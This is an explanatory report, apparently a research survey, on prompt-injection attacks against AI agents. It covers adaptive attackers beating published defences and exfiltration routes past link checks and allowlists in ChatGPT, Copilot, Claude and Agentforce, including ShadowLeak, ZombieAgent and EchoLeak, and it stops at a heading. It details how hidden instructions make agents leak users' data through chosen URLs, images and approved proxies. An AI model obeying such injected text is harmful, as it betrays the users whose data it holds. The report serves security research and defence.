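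An attacker can realistically know this much about any open-source defence, because its code is public. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT (a defence that limits an agent's actions to a plan based on the user's request). The assistants worked out each defence's assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

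### Do adaptive attackers just get more tries?

Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with a search of up to 800 queries, and counted a scenario as a success if any query worked. Repetition alone could account for a large rise in the success rate, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether an attacking model does better when it can see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. On three scenarios, they gave versions with and without this history up to 15 attempts each. The version with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, and the version without it succeeded in none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker that refined its text query by query did better than one that used the same number of queries on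 independent attempts.

Results on the same benchmark show how much a first attempt can miss. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in its 21 scenarios. After one round, attackers had succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude and GPT, and in 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini. (The abstract on the ICML conference website gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The success rate was still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit computing costs.

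These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues found, partly because the attackers had only 15 rounds rather than 800 queries. Each attempt was a new conversation for the defenders. When Jain and colleagues let the defenders remember earlier attempts in three scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. An attacker who repeatedly emails an agent that starts afresh each time would not face a defender that remembers earlier attempts.

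Nasr and colleagues justify their large budget by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware isn't secure in the way good encryption is. Their attacks also needed few queries. In the scenarios where the search attack eventually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Most searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries.

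In the tests on filters, however, the search could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. Ma and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is present, learns only how often the hostile text worked, and has six rounds of revision. This attacker still raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even a weak attacker can therefore expose a problem that a static test misses, but the 71% reported by Nasr and colleagues is not a forecast of such an attacker's success rate.

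The attacker's success also depended on how much of the task the user left open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever outside content required. In the second case, hostile text can look like part of the task, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect.

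An attacker may also need repeated access to the target model. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. When they developed attacks against GPT-5 directly, about 5% succeeded, and at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of scenarios. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks and found that they worked 67% of the time on the original model but only 12% of the time on the others. The need for access offers limited protection, because anyone can pay to use most commercial models.

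These figures can't safely be used to rank defences, because the models, tasks, budgets and feedback differed. Nasr and colleagues say so about their own results, since they followed each defence's original evaluation where they could instead of using one common test. They claim only that the original evaluations were misleading. Comparing one defence's results on one model before and after the attacker adapts supports that claim. Comparing PIGuard's 71% with the 95% for prompt sandwiching gives little indication of how either would do elsewhere.

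### Stacking detectors

Using several detectors works well if they miss different messages, because one might catch an attack that another misses. But an attacker who can test against all the detectors together will look for a message that they all miss.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several defences. For example, they added PIGuard to Llama 3.3 70B and to MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injection. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate on both models, but the search attack still succeeded in 61% of scenarios against the original Llama model and 64% against MetaSecAlign, so the extra training gave no further benefit.

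*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a better result for a stack of 34 detectors. The full stack caught all 20 attacks that the researchers wrote to exploit a known limit of one detector. It caught 14 with its meaning-based classifier turned off. The attacks were adapted only to that one detector, and the paper warns against treating the result as proof that the stack is unbeatable. The stack caught 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in long business documents.

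Zhan, Fang and colleagues thought that combining their three detectors might work better than using any one alone, but did not test this. The case for stacking detectors therefore remains fairly weak. Stacking makes attacks harder and catches careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues accept, but nobody in these studies showed that it stops an attacker who adapts to every detector in the stack.

### Newer models

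By late 2026, the older tests had become too easy for the leading models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Human-written attacks from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

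Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, made up of sixteen AI agents in eight teams of two. The agents search for hostile text, share notes and copy one another's best results, with up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which these agents succeeded when running on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
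|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly harder to fool than the other models, including the three open-weight ones at the bottom of the table, but its result also depends on which model attacks it. Three weaker Gemini models succeeded in 1% of scenarios or fewer within 150 queries, so a tester who used only those attackers would have found it almost unbeatable. A good score may become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the defending model has not changed.

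These figures are probably higher than they would be for a real product, because Google DeepMind turned off the protections that normally surround its models and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model might log made-up health data for a stranger but refuse to send that stranger a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure resistance to injected instructions separately from the ability to recognise a dangerous request. They add that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its normal protections on.

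Researchers who propose defences have also begun to test them more rigorously. For example, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) evaluates its method against six adaptive attacks.

### Variants or new routes?

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers held constant where the hostile text arrives and which action the attacker must get the agent to take. The attacker could change only the text, so a successful attack is usually a variant rather than a reroute.

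The new wording was often of a familiar type. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat prompting defences and those that beat the same models without them. Knowing the defence mattered more against MELON, where it let the attacker write text that took effect in the first run but not the second. Even then, the agent made the same forbidden tool call.

McHugh's classification helps to separate a variant of an attack from a reroute. It divides an injection into seven components. Five describe the hostile text, including its cover story, any disguise and the instruction itself. The other two describe how the text gets in and how the results get back to the attacker. Under this scheme, an attacker who changes only the text has produced a variant, while one who changes the way in or the way out has rerouted the attack.

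In *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish six ways hostile text can influence a model, such as by changing who appears to have given an instruction or why the model should comply. They collected more than 444,000 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and classified several thousand of them. Widely used agent tests covered only some of the six types, and contestants in LLMail-Inject favoured types that those tests under-represent. Damianakis and Psounis also suspect that a search making small changes to known attacks will rarely move from one type to another. If so, a defence that withstands heavy paraphrasing may still be weak against a different type of attack.

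In one experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks across six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, but the effect was uneven. In two scenarios where the attacker relied on false authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a third, where the attacker tried to extract a password, they stayed at 18 of 45. Each scenario had its own goal, so the experiment does not show an attacker switching methods to reach the same goal.

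Zhan, Fang and colleagues came closer to testing a whole attack chain, because half of their scenarios required the agent to fetch private data and then send it out. They optimised the hostile text only for the first step. On the Vicuna agent, adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 48% to 90% for the first step, but only from 64% to 75% for the second. The second step so became the main obstacle, and the researchers did not try another way of sending the data.

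A test of rerouting would need to let the attacker choose among several routes into and out of the agent, like the attacker who picks the best of the mail assistant's six routes. Such a test would matter most for defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. These defences mostly withstood reworded attacks in the tests by Ma and colleagues, because rephrasing a message does not change which actions the software permits. An attacker facing such a defence has to find a permitted action that achieves the same goal.

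## What happened when companies restricted the links an agent may open?

Each restriction stopped the attack that had prompted it, but researchers kept finding other ways to get data out. From 2023 to 2026, OpenAI tightened the rules on ChatGPT's links several times, and the later attacks could send much less data per request. An agent that isn't allowed to write its own web addresses can still reveal information through its choice of which ready-made address to open. This gap kept reappearing, first in ChatGPT and then in Anthropic's Claude.

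### Why opening a link can send data out

A link can leak data, as in the earlier mail assistant example, because the website receives the full address and can log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the user may not notice, because an agent can make the same kind of request in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

Checking an agent's written answers rarely catches attacks that trigger unintended requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed links. Hostile text caused an unintended request about 89% of the time, and checks of the agent's answers missed 95% of the successful attacks. Companies have therefore tried to control the requests instead.

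### The first link check

In April 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that hostile text could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server, with data from the conversation in the image's address. The data would reach the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same weakness, which Microsoft fixed in May by blocking most images. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger recalls that OpenAI had little interest in fixing the problem.

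OpenAI's first fix, in December 2023, made ChatGPT's web app check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. This blocked the obvious attack, in which the address contained the user's data. Rehberger tested the check on the day he noticed it and described the results in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, so an attacker could still leak a little text slowly. OpenAI had not published its criteria, so he could not tell why only some addresses passed.

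The check also protected only the web app. Each app had to request it separately, and the iPhone app did not. Rehberger suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every app. In 2024, OpenAI released Mac and Android apps that also lacked it.

By then ChatGPT had a memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a hostile web page could store an instruction in that memory, which made the Mac app leak every later conversation. Rehberger demonstrated this to OpenAI in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix stopped the app from leaking data through images, but a web page could still write to the memory. OpenAI had closed his earlier report about such writes, classifying them as a model safety issue rather than a security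 issue.

The simplest reason for a link check to fail is that it doesn't cover every place where a link can load, and this problem recurred elsewhere. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a leak through the log viewer that OpenAI provides to developers. The viewer displayed images from an agent's answers even if the developer had blocked them in the product itself.

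### Choosing an address instead of writing one

By mid-2024, ChatGPT had a separate rule for its browsing tool, which opens pages rather than displaying images. The tool opened an address only if that address appeared in the prompt. The idea was that an address written in advance cannot contain anything the attacker doesn't already know.

Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, showed that personal information could still leak under this restriction. His hostile text listed one address for each of six age groups and asked ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. The attacker could tell the user's age group from the page ChatGPT requested, even though ChatGPT did not compose the address.

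A rule against composing addresses greatly reduces how much an agent can leak with each request, but doesn't reduce it to zero. An address the agent composes could carry a whole paragraph. Choosing one of *N* addresses reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A choice among eight addresses can therefore reveal up to three bits, and a choice among six, such as one for each of six age groups, up to about 2.6. Even a single permitted address can leak information, because the agent can either open it or not.

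An attacker can also build a longer message from repeated choices. Schwartzman extracted a postal code this way, helped by ChatGPT's loose matching of addresses. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited him to ten characters. The attack also required the victim to paste a large piece of text into the chat. When he reported the problem, OpenAI's bug programme classed it as not applicable.

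The image check also trusted certain websites as a whole, and attackers could use some of them to collect data. Rehberger reported several such bypasses in October 2024. The security company Tenable independently reported a similar one that December, according to its *TRA-2025-06* (2025). Some of Rehberger's bypasses still worked in 2025, when he used one to extract a user's chat history, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

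Tenable's researchers could not alter the trusted links they used, so they prepared one for each letter. This was much the same method as Schwartzman's, used against a different control. Rehberger says that further checks, added around August 2025, stopped his own attacks. In November, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported that several of its demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5.

### ShadowLeak

While OpenAI was tightening the image check, one of its newer tools had no comparable limit. Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode for long research tasks, could read a user's Gmail and open web pages. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and include them in a web address. The attack required nothing from the user beyond asking Deep Research to go through the day's mail.

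This was rerouting because the data left through the agent's browser, which the image check did not cover. The request also came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so the user's employer could not detect it by monitoring its own network.

The model refused plain requests to send personal data, and it sometimes searched for a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware's researchers revised the email until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. They reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them. Radware (2025) announced the attack on 18 September.

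After the fix, ChatGPT opened only the exact URLs it was given and refused to add anything to them, even when told to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes this rule as OpenAI's response to ShadowLeak. The rule closely resembles the browsing rule that Schwartzman had bypassed more than a year earlier.

### ZombieAgent

On 26 September 2025, eight days after the ShadowLeak announcement, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around the new rule. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the hostile email supplied a set of fixed addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening the matching addresses in order. Because it never altered an address, the rule did not block it. As with ShadowLeak, the user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with email for the attack to work.

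Bugcrowd, the company that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Dan Goodin's January 2026 report for Ars Technica, after the fix ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. Under the earlier rule, an attacker could write the list of permitted addresses by sending an email.

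Radware also found a gap in a rule about ChatGPT's memory. Users can connect ChatGPT to outside accounts such as Gmail through what OpenAI calls connectors. The rule stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connector there, so a hostile email could not plant a lasting instruction. A second rule stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory.

The first rule stopped ChatGPT from reading its memory after using a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. Radware planted an instruction in the memory through a shared file, without using a connector. In later chats, ChatGPT read that instruction and then fetched the attacker's email. The addresses were in the email, not the memory, so the second rule did not apply either. Radware does not say whether the December fix blocked this order of use.

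No restriction on links would have prevented all the harm Radware demonstrated. In one test, hostile instructions altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice.

### Checking links against a public index

When OpenAI explained its current link check in January 2026, it said it had considered allowing only well-known websites. It decided against this because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people start clicking through them.

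OpenAI checks whether the exact address an agent is about to open was already public. It looks for the address in an index built by a crawler, a program that collects pages across the web and has no access to anyone's conversations. An address that an agent has just composed from a user's data is very unlikely to be in that index. The agent can open indexed addresses automatically. For any other address, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning.

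An attacker now needs a set of addresses that the crawler has already found, instead of any addresses that fit in an email, but the agent's choice among them still carries information. Rehberger reports that OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this remaining leak, which he first described in 2023. He doubts that needing indexed pages would much hinder someone with a large website. He suggests letting an agent visit each address only once per session, which would make it harder to spell out a message but would still allow a small leak. He still considers the check a significant improvement.

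Rehberger also worried that some teams at OpenAI might not apply the check to their products. One later test is consistent with that. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) includes a server log from 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's explanation. In it, ChatGPT's browsing tool opened an address that contained a fictitious user's birthday. If the address was new, the check should have caught it. But this was a single demonstration, and it's impossible to tell from the attacker's server log whether the check was missing, not yet active on that account, or defeated in some other way.

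*The Framing Gap* (2026) later reported a more favourable result when it tested whether hostile content could make an agent disclose a secret. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model the researchers accessed through OpenAI's API leaked the secret in up to 100% of attempts. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the difference to the link check or any other protection. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

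The optional Lockdown Mode deals with the remaining signal more directly, because an attacker can't learn from their website which cached page the agent chose. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research, and OpenAI says most people don't need the mode, so most users still depend on the index check.

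### Claude's web-fetching rule

Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude, released to developers in September 2025, restricted links based on where an address came from rather than whether it was public. Claude could open addresses that the user had provided or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages, but it could not construct its own. Anthropic's documentation warned of a "residual risk" that private data could still escape.

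When the tool came out, Willison (2025) noted that many applications insert outside content into what the model receives as the user's message, so an attacker's address could count under the rule as one the user had provided. He also tried the tool in the consumer version of Claude, where it refused to open an address that Claude had composed, and he concluded that attackers could not use it to extract data. His test was sound for composed addresses, but it didn't cover an attacker who supplies the addresses for Claude to choose from.

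Ayush Paul's attack, mentioned in the first section, did this. Paul published it on 9 July 2026, according to *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog. He built a website for a fictitious coffee shop, with instructions telling Claude to find its user's profile by following links letter by letter. Each page supplied the next set of links, so the rule allowed Claude to open them. The site showed the hostile text only to Claude, so a human visitor would have seen nothing unusual (Willison, 2026).

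Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages, so a hostile page can no longer supply links for Claude to choose from. Claude can still choose among addresses that the user enters or that its search tool returns. The change makes the tool less useful, since following links from page to page is an ordinary part of research.

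The permission that Paul exploited had been in Anthropic's public documentation for ten months. Radware had published the same kind of attack on ChatGPT six months before him. A company that tested its own product against each published attack could have found this gap without waiting for an outside researcher.

### Did real attackers use these gaps?

No real attacker is known to have used any of these gaps. Rehberger, Schwartzman, Radware, Tenable and Paul all describe their own tests. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that no thefts occurred, especially for attacks like ShadowLeak, which left no trace on the user's computer. Evidence of a theft would most likely be in OpenAI's logs.

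Attackers also had time to find the same gaps. The table shows how long the gaps in ChatGPT stayed open after a researcher reported them.

| Gap in ChatGPT | Reported | Fixed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from any website | April 2023 | December 2023, in the web app only | About 8 months |
| No link check in the Mac app, with a lasting leak through memory | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 3 months |
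| Rehberger's bypasses of the image check | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | About 10 months |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |

These periods understate the exposure, because each gap existed before anyone reported it. The Mac app, for instance, lacked a check, and Rehberger had already pointed out the same problem in the iPhone app in December 2023.

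## Why did attacks get through trusted destinations and output filters?

Most of the safeguards in these attacks worked as designed, but data still got out. In some cases, an approved website or service passed the data on to the attacker. In others, a check ran after the data had left, or a filter parsed text differently from the program that later acted on it. Microsoft's Copilot assistants have the fullest public record of all three problems, because researchers published four attacks on them between June 2025 and August 2026 and described the safeguards each attack encountered.

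### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Security extracted an organisation's internal data with one email sent from outside it. The attack began when an employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material. The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything.

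Four safeguards stood in the way:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. It missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link, but not other notations that the chat page also turned into working links.
- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a browser may load a page's images, excluded the attacker's site.
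- Copilot normally cited the documents behind an answer. The email told it not to cite the email, and Copilot complied.

The researchers found the final route in stages. Their first version put a link in Copilot's answer, and the employee had to click it. They switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the content security policy blocked it. So they searched the approved sites for a service that would fetch another address on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but one in Teams, Microsoft's chat product, needed no invitation. The browser contacted only Microsoft, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server sent the data to the attacker.

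This gave the researchers three routes out: the link, SharePoint and Teams. Removing the Teams service from the approved list would have left the other two, although both needed some help from the employee. Each route relied on a notation that the link filter missed, so correcting the filter would have closed all three, provided the correction covered every such notation, of which Ravia lists several.

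According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Security reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft made its first repairs by April and a full fix in May. They write that Microsoft now strips the missed notation and embedded images from outside content, and has added options that restrict Copilot's use of messages from outside the organisation. Those options can block the hostile text itself, regardless of how it would have sent data out, but Copilot may then miss useful emails.

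Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as Matsuoka notes. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

### Checks that ran once or too late

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The attacker put a prompt in a link to the genuine Copilot site. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it.

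Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, got past the first safeguard by giving Copilot a pretext. The second safeguard applied only to the first request, so they had Copilot make each request twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but left it in on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to the first request to save time.

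After that, the attacker's website could send Copilot new instructions with each reply, even if the victim had closed the chat. Security software that inspected only the original link would therefore have detected little of what the attacker was taking. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its January 2026 updates and that there was no evidence of real-world use.

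Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used a similar link against Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's email, calendars and files. A filter turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text to stop the browser from loading images. The filter ran only after the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

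A content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's site directly, but it allowed Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from other websites for analysis. Bing's server therefore delivered the data to the attacker, much as the Teams server had in EchoLeak. Ravia's published list of approved sites for Microsoft 365 Copilot had already included Bing. If Microsoft had checked that list for services that fetch outside addresses, it might have found this route about a year earlier.

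Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical on its own scale, though its standard severity score was a moderate 6.5 because the attack required a click. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and had no evidence of malicious use.

### What would fixing one link in SearchLeak have done?

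Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses: the prompt in the link, the late filter and Bing's image search. Fixing any one of them would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but an attacker might still have gotten the same data by a route that didn't depend on it.

If Microsoft had only stopped links from running prompts, hostile text could still have reached Copilot by other means, such as email. Any attacker who got text past the classifier could still have exploited the filter's late timing and the route out through Bing.

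If Microsoft had only removed Bing's image search from the approved list, an attacker would have needed another approved service that fetches outside addresses. Aim Security had found two such services and Varonis found a third, so there may have been others.

Making the filter act before the browser displayed anything would probably have closed more routes than either of the other two fixes. It would have applied however the hostile text arrived and whichever approved service the attacker used. But it would have covered only data that leaves through Copilot's displayed answer, and only if the filter recognised every form of web code that the browser would act on. EchoLeak had got past an earlier filter that did not recognise all of those forms.

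This reasoning doesn't prove that another complete route existed in June 2026. Varonis did not test Copilot with only one weakness repaired, and does not say in its account which of the three Microsoft changed. Microsoft could check for another route by making one repair at a time on a test system and letting attackers try again after each.

### Failed fixes and repeated flaws

The researchers' own accounts of EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak do not support The Next Web's description of them as a series in which each attack bypassed the protections from the previous fix. The attacks involved different products, and researchers reported one of them before the fix it might seem to have bypassed.

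| Attack | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Before June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 |

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it was not a way around the EchoLeak fix. SearchLeak used Reprompt's entry method in a different product. Microsoft had known about that method since August 2025, which suggests it either didn't check its other assistants for the same weakness or checked and missed it.

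Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is a harder case because it concerns the same product as Reprompt. A link could fill in the prompt box, but this time the user normally had to press Enter to run the prompt. The researchers asked Copilot why a prompt could not run by itself and kept asking about its explanations. One answer mentioned an undocumented setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. When the researchers tried the setting, it still worked.

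The prompt could then search accounts the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail. The researchers extracted the results through Copilot's ordinary feature for opening and summarising web pages, by having it request an address on their server that contained the data. They also found that a page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of it. Blocking automatic prompts would not have stopped this second attack, because the user makes the request voluntarily.

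Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft released the Reprompt fix in January, so the researchers can't have designed it to defeat that fix. Microsoft patched CoSnitch seven months after that fix. If CoSnitch worked throughout that time, as the patch date suggests, the January fix closed one route to a user's data but left another open in the same product. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone else used CoSnitch.

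SearchLeak comes closest to a reroute around the EchoLeak fix. Both attacks sent an organisation's data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an approved Microsoft service, but SearchLeak used a new entry point and a different service. It counts as a bypass if Microsoft intended its May 2025 fix to stop approved services from forwarding data, in which case the fix was incomplete. The fix may have worked completely if Microsoft only intended to close the reported route.

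A company needs to reconsider a fix that attackers have bypassed, whereas a repeated flaw requires it to apply a fix it already knows to its other products.

### How approved sites leak data in other products

An allowlist usually names a website, but the name reveals little about what the site does with a request or who receives the data. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, notes that it is hard to choose sites that an attacker can't use to collect data. In one extreme case, the default allowlist for Google's Antigravity included a public service designed to record incoming requests.

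ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, used a domain from which Salesforce's policy still allowed images. Salesforce had once used the domain, but the registration had expired, and researchers at Noma Security registered it. They put hostile text into a public form for potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about that entry, the agent added an image from that domain with customer data in the image's address, and the researchers received the data.

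Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing a new restriction on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company regained control of the domain and blocked its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. Recovering the domain closed only the demonstrated route. Restricting addresses was a broader fix, but it depends on Salesforce keeping the new list accurate, which it had failed to do with the old one.

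On 25 August, Salesforce began requiring human confirmation before its agents took certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* presents this change as protection against prompt injection. The requirement would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which leaked data through an image rather than through any of those actions.

The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (April 2026) described further leaks that Capsule Security had found in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Like ForcedLeak, these began with public forms, and both companies issued patches. The Agentforce leak may have bypassed the ForcedLeak fix, but the shared starting point doesn't establish this, because that fix restricted where data could go, not what could enter through a form.

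The email app Superhuman had a different problem, which was that it approved a site that stores data for anyone. Its policy allowed images from the Google domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that a request to the right address on that domain fills in and submits a form. The assistant produced an image with such an address, and when the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

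Removing Google's domain from the list would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also search the web and open any address, and an attacker could have had it send the emails that way. Superhuman received the first report on Friday 5 December 2025. On Monday it disabled the vulnerable features, which protected users while it looked for related routes, and on Tuesday it released its first patch. It extended the patches to other parts of its products on 18 December, and released more on 11 January after PromptArmor reported further findings.

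A few months later, PromptArmor found that attackers could also use Google Forms to get emails out of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI fixed it. The similarity between the two flaws suggests that developers were still approving sites without checking what strangers could do with them. It isn't evidence of how well Superhuman's fix worked, because Codex is another company's product.

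Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran code in an isolated environment that could reach very few websites, including Anthropic's service for developers. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a hostile document made the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The list of allowed websites limited which companies could receive files but didn't limit which customer's account they went to. PromptArmor carried out the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and used the same upload weakness against the stronger Opus 4.5 in a separate test.

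PromptArmor published the attack in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the earlier finding to October 2025, though it names Claude Code as the affected product. The attack therefore used a known weakness that Cowork had inherited, and did not have to bypass a fix. Anthropic warned users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, and TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that the company was updating the isolated environment to restrict file access.

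Microsoft's Copilot Cowork treated its user as a safe recipient, so it sent them emails and Teams messages without the approval it required for other recipients. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows that such a message could contain an image from the attacker's site, and that opening the message sent data to that site. The data included links that let anyone download the user's files without signing in. The attack succeeded in all five trials, and also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading model.

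PromptArmor published this attack in May 2026. Its report describes the attack as a risk in the product's design and includes no response from Microsoft. Administrators can block file downloads from SharePoint, but employees can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. Requiring approval for messages to the user might also help, but only if the user could see the message's contents, which Copilot Cowork's activity log did not show in PromptArmor's test.

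The evidence for all these cases comes from researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what the products allowed but not whether any real thefts occurred.

### Filters on commands

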